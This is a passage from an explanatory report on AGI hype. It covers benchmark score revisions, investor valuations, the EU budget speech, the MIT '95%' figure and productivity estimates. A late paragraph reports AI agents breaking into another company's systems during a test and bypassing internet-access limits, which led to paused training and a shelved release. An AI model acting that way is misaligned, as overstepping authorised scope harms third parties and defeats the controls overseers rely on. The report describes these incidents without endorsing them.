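The version that the public can use may be weaker than the one in the laboratory. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench without its production safeguards, but the released version refuses to write exploits. A security researcher who tested the released version would mostly measure refusals, and might wrongly conclude that the model can't hack. OpenAI's launch page first listed Sol's score on the test with recent vulnerabilities as 5.5%, then changed it to 11.5%, a result from a level of reasoning effort that customers can't buy. OpenAI told Forlini that it might go back to 5.5%. That figure is right for customers, but 11.5% is the relevant one for judging what OpenAI's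 own staff, or a thief who stole Sol, could do with it.

People can also raise the standard after a system succeeds. ARC Prize expected the number of moves to separate people from AI for longer than it did, and is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. It never promised that ARC-AGI-3 would prove AGI, and it needs a harder test to measure newer models. But the standard for ARC-AGI-3 was the performance of ordinary members of the public, many of whom might fail a test of open-ended innovation. If AI had to pass such a test to count as generally intelligent, the standard would no longer be a typical person.

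One protection is to set the tasks in advance. At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, agreed on ten tasks for a bet about AI. On the day Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had managed any of them. If an AI does complete one, he can't say that the task was too easy.

### What would break the chain

Tasks that did not exist when a model was trained give the best protection against it answering from memory. OpenAI's test with recent vulnerabilities is a good example, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the 39.0% as well as the 100%. But a test like this soon needs new tasks, because next year's models may learn about this summer's vulnerabilities from what people write about them.

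Independent runs catch other errors. ARC Prize ran both harnesses itself and could publish on launch day only because it had tested the model beforehand. Outside checks can therefore be timely, but they depend on the company's consent. Publishing on time was not enough, because most readers saw the result in OpenAI's table rather than ARC Prize's. A table that put Astra's 62.7% in the same row as Sol's 7.8%, with the 99.9% on a separate line, would have prevented most of the confusion. ARC Prize now plans to list labeled results from both harnesses on its leaderboard.

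The table should also include cost. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra's best run cost $18,817, which would have paid for about 1,470 human attempts. Astra uses fewer moves than most people, but people still seem to cost less, so a definition of AGI that includes efficiency has to specify whether it is measured in moves or money.

Companies could also report what changed when they revise a score. Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page and found that several figures had changed within hours, some more than once. Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the hardest FrontierMath problems fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford suspected "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under different conditions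 until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, was less suspicious because the model's settings and the grading often change in the last days before a launch, but he would like companies to explain each revision.

One of the changes may have an innocent explanation. OpenAI's draft for journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and the published page gave 99.9%. In ARC Prize's table, the first figure is the adapter's result at maximum effort and the second is its result at high effort. OpenAI's page states that it reports the best score at any effort. The six adapter runs average 98.3%, so choosing the best of them added less than two points.

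Reuel and Hardy noticed that OpenAI's technical documentation does not give the number of questions, so readers can't do the same calculation for the hallucination rate. With 100 questions, the difference between 4.2% and 2% is about two answers, which could easily be luck. With 10,000 questions, it is 220 answers, and something about the test must have changed.

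## How do such claims reach investors and policymakers, and what do they change?

A claim that general intelligence is near can raise the value of an AI company even if most investors doubt it, because even a small chance of enormous profits is valuable. Such claims also reach governments. In May 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told a budget conference that she expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026, and the Commission later disclosed that she had relied on statements by three company heads. Sceptical claims can spread just as widely on weak evidence. In August 2025, investors sold technology shares after reading that 95% of organisations had gained nothing from generative AI.

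### Why an earlier date is worth money

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's future profits. Investors pay less for profits that are further away because they could earn a return elsewhere while they wait. Suppose a company would earn $100 billion a year from the day it built AGI, and investors want a return of 10% a year. The company would be worth $1 trillion on that day, since $100 billion is 10% of $1 trillion. If AGI is n years away, the company is worth $1 trillion ÷ 1.1ⁿ today.

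| Expected arrival of AGI | Value of the company today |
|---|---|
| In 20 years | $149 billion |
| In 10 years | $386 billion |
| In 5 years | $621 billion |

An early date for AGI can raise an investor's valuation of the company even if the investor thinks the date is probably wrong. An investor who expects AGI in 20 years might value the company at $149 billion, but at $621 billion if AGI were five years away. If an announcement persuades them that there is a 10% chance of AGI in five years, their valuation becomes 0.9 × 149 + 0.1 × 621 = $196 billion, almost a third higher.

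The example leaves out competition. If five companies built AGI in the same year, they might undercut one another until customers got most of the benefit, and an earlier arrival would then be worth much less to each company's shareholders.

Companies spend much of the money they raise on chips and data centres. The AI Now Institute argues that promises of AGI keep this investment going, because the largest companies need ever more computing power to continue on their present path. People can then treat the spending as evidence for the promises, since cautious firms presumably would not spend so much on a fantasy. The Centre for Future Generations reasons partly in this way when it cites "sustained investment from traditionally conservative companies", along with faster technical progress and earlier expert forecasts, as grounds for thinking that AI could transform society within years.

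Investment shows what a company's managers believe, or what they are afraid to miss. If their beliefs come from the same AI progress and forecasts, their investment is not evidence independent of them. Managers may know things that outsiders don't, so their spending is some evidence, but weaker than its size suggests.

A company that raises money by promising AGI by an early date can bring AGI closer, because the money can buy more computing power, which has helped to produce better models. The money may still not be enough to reach AGI, and most respondents to the AAAI survey doubted that scaling alone would get there.

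### How much money is involved

The Centre for Future Generations reported that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon spent nearly $170 billion on AI in the first three quarters of 2024, and expected them to spend more than $250 billion in 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), the four companies spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026. The two sets of figures may not cover the same kinds of spending, and some of the money pays for ordinary cloud services.

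Investors often judge whether a company's price is high by dividing its value by its yearly revenue. In early 2025 the Centre for Future Generations put this ratio at about 12 for software companies, 19 for financial services and 30 for AI start-ups, with some start-ups as high as 150. OpenAI's was 46. A high ratio can mean that a company is overpriced or that investors expect its sales to grow a lot.

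OpenAI's price has since risen a great deal, while its ratio of price to revenue has probably fallen. In September 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* that the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a price well above March's $852 billion. Its annual revenue is uncertain. The Business Times put it above $40 billion in August, and Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in late September. The ratio would be 35 on the first figure and 20 on the second. Both figures are annualised, meaning that recent sales are scaled up to a full year, which lowers the ratio for a fast-growing company. The $1.4 trillion was also only the price OpenAI hoped to get.

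If OpenAI were valued at 12 times revenue, like an ordinary software company, it would need sales of about $117 billion a year to be worth $1.4 trillion. If its sales are already $70 billion, they would have to grow by two-thirds. That could happen without AGI, so the valuation is poor evidence that investors expect AGI soon. Investors seem to assume that OpenAI's profit margins will eventually match a software company's. That is far from certain, because every answer from a large model costs money to produce. In early 2025 the Centre cited an estimate that OpenAI would not take in more cash than it spent until 2029.

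In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that the risk of a sharp market fall had increased and that shares in AI-focused technology companies looked especially expensive. The same week Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, said that valuations were heading towards the levels of the internet boom 25 years earlier. Neither said when a fall might happen, and a warning about risk can be sound even if no crash follows.

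The Bank's committee named both disappointing AI progress and breakthroughs that would reduce the need for data centres as possible triggers. Shareholders in chip makers can therefore lose money because AI progresses too slowly or because someone finds a cheaper way to make it progress. This is another reason share prices are a bad guide to how close AGI is.

### Firms that only claim to use AI

"AI washing" means exaggerating how much one uses or depends on AI. For *The State of AI* (2019), the London investment firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European start-ups reputed to be AI companies. It found no evidence that AI mattered to the product in about 40% of them. Start-ups labelled as AI companies raised 15% to 50% more per funding round than other software companies.

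Outside databases had often applied the label, so many of these firms had not lied, though they had little reason to object to it. The extra money is also weak evidence that the label misled investors, because about 60% of the firms did use AI, and those may have been better businesses. The Centre for Future Generations is less cautious, saying that AI washing pays off with investors and counting it among the signs of a fad.

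Regulators have punished some clearly false claims about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 to settle charges from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Delphia had advertised that it used AI and its clients' data to choose investments, and the commission found that it did not have the AI it described.

The regulator could win because it could check what Delphia's software did, but nobody can check in 2026 whether AGI will arrive in 2028. A small firm that exaggerates what its product does now therefore runs a greater legal risk than a large firm that makes exaggerated forecasts, although the forecasts may move far more money.

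### Where the 95% came from

Sceptical claims can be just as flimsy. NANDA, an MIT Media Lab project, develops standards that let AI agents from different companies work together. Its 2025 report, *The GenAI Divide*, opens with the finding that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI, after companies had invested $30–40 billion in it.

According to Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals GenAI Divide* (2025), the team reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects between January and June 2025, held 52 interviews with people from different organisations, and collected 153 survey answers from senior leaders at four conferences. People who attend conferences or agree to interviews are not a random sample of businesspeople.

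The 95% figure seems to come from data on custom or vendor-sold tools for a particular task. The third column of the table is based on the assumption that the percentages refer to 52 organisations. The team says that sample sizes varied by category, so the real numbers may have been smaller.

| Stage | Share of organisations | Number, if out of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated a task-specific tool | 60% | about 31 |
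| Ran a pilot, or small trial | 20% | about 10 |
| Put the tool into production | 5% | about 3 |

On these figures, the 95% of organisations that "failed" include 40% that never evaluated such a tool and another 40% that evaluated one but did not pilot it. Among organisations that ran a pilot, one in four reached production, a failure rate of 75%. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, the team did calculate the rate from pilots, and reported that about 83% of them led to use. Measuring the two kinds of tool differently makes the gap between them look larger than it is.

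Three organisations out of 52 is also a very small number. Even if the sample were random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 16%.

The definition of success is another problem. A tool counted as successful if users or executives had said it caused a marked and lasting improvement in productivity or profit. If nobody had said this, the team lacked evidence of success, but that doesn't show the tool had zero return. BigDATAwire objects that the team counted pilots with some benefit but no sustained gain in profit as failures, and that the team hardly explained how it had calculated the figure.

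According to the rest of the document, workers at more than 90% of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs, though only 40% of the companies had bought a subscription. Some organisations saved $2 million to $10 million a year on outsourced customer service and document processing. Goedecke, a software engineer and blogger, points out that many people nevertheless cited the report as proof that 95% of all AI use at companies is worthless. He also argues that about 95% of difficult corporate IT projects fail anyway, a number that needs as much checking as NANDA's.

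Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) interprets the same chart as a sign of decent success, because 40% of companies had put general-purpose models to use. That is too generous, because buying chatbot subscriptions for staff is easy and shows little about whether a company earned its money back.

The team also had an interest in the answer. Its report concludes that business tools fail because they don't remember or learn, and recommends agents that do, connected by standards including NANDA's own. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, raises this possible motive but finds no sign that the team skewed its results. Even his careful article misdescribes the method. He writes that the team interviewed 150 executives and surveyed 350 employees, more than double the numbers in the report.

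### What the share prices showed

On 19 August 2025 the Nasdaq, an American index dominated by technology companies, fell 1.4%. Nvidia fell 3.5% and the software company Palantir 9.4%, according to Fortune's *Just don't call it an AI bubble* (2025). Commentators blamed the MIT report, but Sam Altman had also just said that parts of the AI market were in a bubble. *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of 'bubble' in AI* (Nolan, 2025) gave both causes. Kahn explains that Altman meant young private companies, but people sold shares in public ones.

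The report may have had only a small effect. The Nasdaq had fallen at least as much about three weeks earlier, for other reasons. Bitcoin also fell 2.7% on the same day, though corporate AI pilots have no obvious bearing on its price. This suggests that investors were nervous in general.

Kahn also notes that earlier surveys with similar results had not hurt share prices. In 2023 the consulting firm Capgemini found that 88% of AI pilots never reached production. NANDA's figures give a lower rate, 75% of pilots, but the two surveys measured different things. Kahn concludes that investors were looking for a reason to sell. If he is right, their reaction reflected their confidence that week far more than the state of AI in business.

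### One sentence in a budget speech

Politicians rarely say where they got a forecast, so it is usually impossible to trace a claim from a company into government. Von der Leyen's remark is an exception, because critics asked for the documents.

At the EU's annual budget conference on 20 May 2025, President von der Leyen said that when the current budget was negotiated, people thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*).

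On 10 November, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, published an open letter asking her to retract the remark. *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), a Czech blog post, reproduces part of the letter. The signatories write that, after a lengthy process, they learned from a Commission disclosure that she had relied on statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. They call these "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) counted 73 signatories on the first day. A week later there were more than 200.

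The Commission neither withdrew the sentence nor defended it as she had said it. A spokesperson told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the next year, only saying that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested" (*Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). That claim is much weaker, and the evidence supported it. The word "approach" also made the original sentence somewhat easier to defend, since a system can approach human reasoning for years without reaching it.

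The speech also compared two different kinds of source. It gives no source for "around 2050", but the date resembles estimates from surveys of researchers that existed when the EU negotiated its budget in 2019 and 2020. "Next year" came from company leaders, so part of the 24-year shift from 2050 to 2026 came from relying on different people. In the latest AI Impacts survey available in May 2025, researchers' estimate for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, which was 14 years earlier than in the 2016 survey.

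She could also have made a better argument from that survey, because its estimate of a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 is a good reason to keep a budget flexible.

The company leaders did not agree on a date either. Amodei's forecast was close to "next year", but Altman's extended to January 2029. Someone at the Commission seems to have either adopted the earliest date or treated "AGI within a few years" and "human reasoning next year" as the same claim.

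The letter has weaknesses too. A financial motive is a reason to check a claim, but it does not show that the claim is false. The signatories also state as fact that there is a "significant speculative bubble", which is a forecast about prices. Von der Leyen's remark has proved more accurate than they probably expected, at least for mathematics, where AI has since solved problems that had been open for decades. But even if AI did approach human reasoning in 2026, as a defender could say, the Commission lacked good evidence for that in May 2025, so the remark was still hype when she made it.

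### What the sentence changed

In the speech, von der Leyen used the remark to argue for a more flexible budget. She complained that the EU had committed 90% of its budget in advance and could move less than 4% of it freely. Her next example was natural disasters, which are also unpredictable. Her conclusion would hold without the sentence about AI, because uncommitted money is useful whether AGI comes in 2026 or never.

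In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025), Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and Abeba Birhane, who leads an AI accountability laboratory at Trinity College Dublin, criticise the European Commission's AI Continent plan for expecting the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They also criticise the EU's aim of tripling data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Data centres affect residents whether or not AGI arrives. In Ireland, they used 22% of all electricity in 2024, and in the area around Dublin they used 48% in 2023.

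The remark can't have caused that plan, which the Commission published in April 2025, a month before the speech. More likely, the same belief lay behind both. It is hard to say how much of the data-centre target depends on AGI, because Europe has other reasons to want computing power, such as relying less on American cloud companies.

Shrishak and Birhane's other examples of cost are weaker. The Commission expects to spend about €7 million over three years on its own generative AI tool for staff, which is little for an institution of its size. A tool for drafting documents can also be worthwhile without AGI. The tool runs on cloud contracts for which the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million between 2020 and 2024, but those payments began more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

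The letter's most serious charge, reported by The National (2025), is that relying on the companies whose leaders the Commission quoted may weaken its ability to regulate them. The Commission enforces the EU's AI Act against some of these companies. An official who believes that AGI is a year away might hurry to restrain them, or might fear that restraint would leave Europe behind. Neither the speech nor the letter shows which way the belief pushed the Commission.

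The Commission may also have checked its sources carelessly. According to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*, the ICCL complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, after finding that ChatGPT had generated at least one link in the Commission's reply to a request for documents. Using a chatbot to find sources does no harm if someone then reads them and checks who wrote them.

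### Whom the warnings serve

The AI Now Institute argues that even frightening talk of AGI serves the companies, because a system that could end civilisation sounds powerful, and that attracts investors. Such warnings also create the impression of an arms race that America must win against China, which encourages governments to help American firms. AI Now adds that the people who speak most loudly about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed the industry up.

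Advocates can also use the prospect of AGI to justify public spending. Eric Schmidt has defended the energy use of data centres by arguing that people are badly organised to solve climate change and that AGI has a better chance. If the expected benefit is large enough, almost any downside looks small beside it. Investors make the same calculation with their own money, but people who live near a power plant did not choose to take the risk.

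AI Now overstates parts of its case. It says that AI firms constantly claim AGI is "months or weeks away", but the company forecasts in RAND's review ranged from one to four years. It also repeats the common mistake of treating the AAAI survey's 76% as the view of every respondent. Its argument is also hard to test, because AI Now counts both companies' promises of benefits and their warnings of disaster as marketing.

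Actions that cost a company money are better evidence of its motives than its words. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a test, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It paused more training in September after another agent got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. That month, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked the industry to coordinate on a slower pace, and Altman agreed.

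The shelved release is evidence against the simplest version of AI Now's argument, that the danger is a sales pitch, because a company that wanted only to sound powerful could have issued the warnings and released the model anyway. It is weaker evidence that the companies put safety ahead of profit. OpenAI had legal and political reasons to stop after its agents attacked another firm, and a slower pace for everyone would suit the companies already ahead. In February, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, so that it would not fall behind competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

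The bad news did not visibly hurt OpenAI with investors either. The report that it was seeking $1.4 trillion came a day after the report of the shelved release. AI Now could argue that investors took the danger as a sign of strength, though a more ordinary explanation is that they were looking at revenue.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that he meant some of his urgency to make governments act. Someone with that aim might, with good intentions, give a date earlier than they expect, as a parent tells a child that the train leaves ten minutes before it does. But officials can't tell how far the speaker has moved the date. Once they suspect an adjustment, they may discount the next warning too, even if it is accurate.

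The Centre for Future Generations argues that officials who dismiss everything as hype also take a risk. It says that many dismissive arguments underestimate how soon AI could change society, and that if the time is short, decisions made now matter more than later ones. It calls for "responsible action, not reckless acceleration". Part of its reasoning is that people judge AI by its silliest mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry". Users can choose to apply AI only where it is strongest, so its best abilities determine much of the benefit and danger.

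That is a good argument, because forecasts vary so widely that a government would be wrong to plan as though early AGI were either impossible or certain. The argument supports cheap measures that remain useful if AGI is late, such as hiring staff who can test AI systems, but it doesn't justify every expensive one.

The Centre's own briefing for officials shows how hard it is to sort such claims. As evidence that AI has real value outside tests, it cited an MIT study reporting that scientists using AI discovered 44% more materials. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the study's data or results. The Centre had probably written its briefing before then, and plenty of economists had also believed the study.

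## What do the reports imply for productivity and growth?

Estimates of how much AI will add to economic growth differ more than a hundredfold. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects about 0.07 percentage points a year over a decade. In some models where machines replace most human work, productivity grows by more than 18% a year. Most economists' forecasts are closer to Acemoglu's. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute, found that the median economist expects the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the median forecast for annual growth in the late 2040s is only 3.5%.

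Every such forecast combines an assumption about what AI can do with one about diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use. Suppose one economist thinks that AI could do 60% of the economy's tasks but that firms will use it for only a tenth of those. Another thinks that AI could do 20% and that firms will use it for half of those. The first economist thinks AI is more capable but expects it to affect 6% of tasks, while the second expects 10%.

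### Acemoglu's calculation

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) estimates the effect of AI on total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. He relies on Hulten's theorem, by which a cost saving in one part of the economy raises overall productivity in proportion to the size of that part:

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

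If AI cut costs by 10% in a fifth of the economy, productivity would rise by 2%. Acemoglu's own figures are much smaller:

1. Language models could substantially speed up about 19.9% of tasks.
2. Companies will find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI saves 27% of the labour cost of a task, an average from early studies of call-centre workers and of people doing writing tasks.
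4. Labour makes up 57% of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is 0.27 × 0.57, or 15.4%.

The gain is 4.6% × 15.4%, or about 0.7% over ten years. In a $30 trillion economy, that would be worth about $210 billion a year by the end of the decade. Tripling the affected share would triple the gain.

| Share of tasks affected | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu) | 0.7% | 0.07 points |
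| 13.8% (three times as many) | 2.1% | 0.2 points |
| 19.9% (every task AI could speed up) | 3.1% | 0.3 points |
| 50% | 7.7% | 0.7 points |

Karger and colleagues estimate that the computer boom of the late 1990s added about 0.65 percentage points a year to productivity growth. To match that, AI would have to affect nearly half of all tasks, if it cut the cost of those tasks by as much as Acemoglu estimates.

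Other economists have used the same approach with less cautious inputs. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) includes more occupations and gets a gain of 1.5% by 2035, about twice Acemoglu's. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel of 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, at least seven times Acemoglu's annual figure. The estimates vary with how quickly firms adopt AI and how many tasks are worth automating, which Acemoglu also has to judge in his second step.

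The 27% is also open to dispute. It comes from early models, which suggests it is now too low. But *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) repeats Acemoglu's own warning that it could be too high, because early studies mostly covered easy tasks and AI will save less on complicated ones.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) estimates a gain of 19.9%, 28 times Acemoglu's, using a much larger saving. The calculation is 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57, where 1.751 is a productivity boost of 175%, projected from experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers. It omits Acemoglu's second step, which amounts to assuming that firms use AI for every task it could speed up. It also uses a rise in output where the formula needs a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. Someone who produces 2.75 times as much per hour needs 64% less time for the same work. Using 64% reduces the gain to 7.2%, and restoring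 Acemoglu's second step reduces it to 1.7%. Even this figure is approximate, since Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes.

### When AI does the research

Acemoglu's formula counts savings on the work people do today. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that he dismisses the most important channel, research, in a single sentence. Making a call centre cheaper raises productivity once, but if AI speeds up research, productivity can keep growing faster, because each discovery adds to what the economy can do. The post suggests that even a modest change, in which more fields make discoveries with heavy computing, could double productivity growth.

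Growth models can predict even faster growth when AI automates research entirely. Suppose that each time technology doubles in power, machines can do twice as much research, because they are better and cheaper, but the next discoveries are 1.5 times as hard to make. Each doubling then takes 1.5 ÷ 2, or 75%, of the time the last one took. If the first takes 20 years, the next takes 15 and the one after that about 11, and an infinite number of doublings would fit into 80 years. No real economy could do this, so the model must fail at some point, but growth could become extremely fast before then. If discoveries became 2.5 times as hard instead, each doubling would take 25% longer than the last, and growth would slow.

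Models of this kind produce the highest forecasts. Karger and colleagues cite an analysis by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who estimate roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. Others discuss growth of around 30% a year.

The main objection is that bottlenecks limit the gains from AI. If laboratory work takes half the time needed to develop a drug, and AI makes everything else instantaneous, developing the drug still takes half as long as before. *Bridging Distant Ideas* attributes a version of this argument to Jones (2025), who expects the steps that are hardest to improve to limit the effect of AI on research. In a model by Jones and Tonetti (2026), AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas, but the tasks where productivity improves slowly hold back growth. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution,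 which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. When the elasticity is below one, a shortage of human work is hard to make up for, however much machine work there is.

### Which survey answers each view needs

Acemoglu's forecast that AI will raise productivity by only 0.7% assumes that it will affect only 4.6% of work. Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) expect AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, and the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expect 10.1%. If each of those hours brought the saving Acemoglu assumes, productivity would rise by 2.8% or 1.6%, in half the time his forecast covers. People were already doing 5.7% of work with AI's help at the end of 2025. That is more than his 4.6%, but the two figures measure different things, because people can use AI for an hour without saving any money.

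Forecasts of explosive growth depend on machines soon being able to do research without people. Researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey gave 2042 as the date when machines will be able to do every task, and 2098 for every occupation. If a single job that machines can't do is enough to hold up research, the second date is more relevant, and it gives little reason to expect explosive growth before 2050. Neither question covers adoption, so economists who expect slow diffusion could accept the 2042 date without changing their growth forecasts.

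### What economists forecast

Karger and colleagues asked directly for growth forecasts, with separate forecasts for different speeds of AI progress. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public completed the survey. It took about eight hours on average, and the experts were paid $100 an hour. About 3% of the experts contacted finished it. The team reweighted the economists' answers because the sample had too many economists who were European or early in their careers.

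Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, using scenarios like LEAP's. The economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average. The table shows the median forecasts of annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces.

| Group | 2025–29 | 2025–29, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–49 | 2045–49, if AI progress is rapid |
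|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists forecast 2.5% growth for the late 2020s, while eight of the nine official and private forecasts that the team collected were between 1.9% and 2.1%. Small differences in growth add up, and by 2050 the American economy would be 25% larger with rapid AI progress than on the economists' overall forecast.

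Still, the rapid scenario includes AI that compresses years of research into months or days, which the growth models require, and no group's median came close to 30%. In their written reasons, the economists most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption, as with electricity and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

The team found that economists disagree much more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how capable AI will be. In the forecasts for 2025–29, differences over the effect of a given level of AI accounted for 16.1% of the total variance, and differences over the pace of AI progress for 0.3%. Most of the remaining variance came from each economist's own uncertainty. The economist Tom Cunningham, by contrast, had argued that the dispute was "about the AI, not about the economics".

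The economists' growth forecasts depend little on the pace of AI progress. Their median forecasts are 2.0% growth with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate and 3.3% with rapid. Weighted by the average probabilities they give these scenarios (38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%), the forecasts average 2.5%. If the economists instead put 50% on rapid progress, 35% on moderate and 15% on slow, the average would rise only to 2.9%. People who think that even very capable AI adds about one percentage point to growth can disagree about AI progress and still forecast similar growth. But disagreement about AI progress could explain most of the gap between these economists and the people who forecast 30% growth, who may imagine a more powerful AI than the rapid scenario describes.

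Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the survey prominently displayed historical growth rates, which may have kept the forecasts close to those rates. Only two of the economists came from the group the team had invited for their fame, such as Nobel laureates. Readers can check Acemoglu's calculation, but the median of 3.5% combines many calculations that respondents only partly explained in writing.

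### Two trials with programmers

Researchers can measure Acemoglu's third number, the saving per task. The strictest attempts come from METR. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced programmers list 246 real tasks on software they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because the programmers defined the tasks before the coin flip, writing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces could not make them look more productive with AI.

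The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. Economists had predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning experts 38%. The experts were much too optimistic about AI on this question, unlike on most test scores.

The result applied to the tools of early 2025 and to people who knew their software very well. That software averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for any change. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might help in other settings, and that later models might help even in this one.

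Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the trial with 57 programmers, including 10 from the first one, and more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers were 18% faster with AI and the new ones 4% faster, but the uncertainty ranges for both estimates included no effect (METR 2026). METR calls the figures unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had withheld some tasks from the trial for that reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

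Suppose a programmer has nine two-hour jobs that AI doesn't speed up, and one job that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. With AI, the total falls from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the programmer keeps the long job out of the trial, the measured saving is zero. METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made them less willing to work without AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) still concludes that newer models cause "material acceleration". That is probably right, but the trial can't measure how large the acceleration is.

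### From more code to more software

A company's own records avoid this problem, because nobody has to volunteer their tasks. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within twelve months. He measured output in pull requests, which are changes that a programmer submits for inclusion in the software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests submitted by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

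Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a 2.09-fold increase, and the company reached its target in the tenth month. Because some of that rise might have happened without AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started to use AI, and subtracted the change among developers whose use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the usage level of April 2026. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept growing with use.

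Developers chose when to start using AI, and the most productive ones may also use it most. Two stricter methods gave much smaller effects, one of them statistically indistinguishable from zero, though He and colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows over time.

The extra pull requests don't look like padding. The median one grew from 35 lines to 61, and most of the increase came without extra working days. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and reviewers coped partly by checking less. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but this crude measure of quality would miss code that is hard to maintain. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper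 bound for the industry. In the company's software from before 2022, the gain was 12% and could have been due to chance.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) looks beyond the writing of code to software releases and app use. It uses data from more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. With all three generations of AI tools, developers saved changes to their code 180% more often, but the number of projects rose by 50% and the number of releases (versions that users can install) by only 30%. Four app marketplaces had somewhat more new apps, but total app use did not increase.

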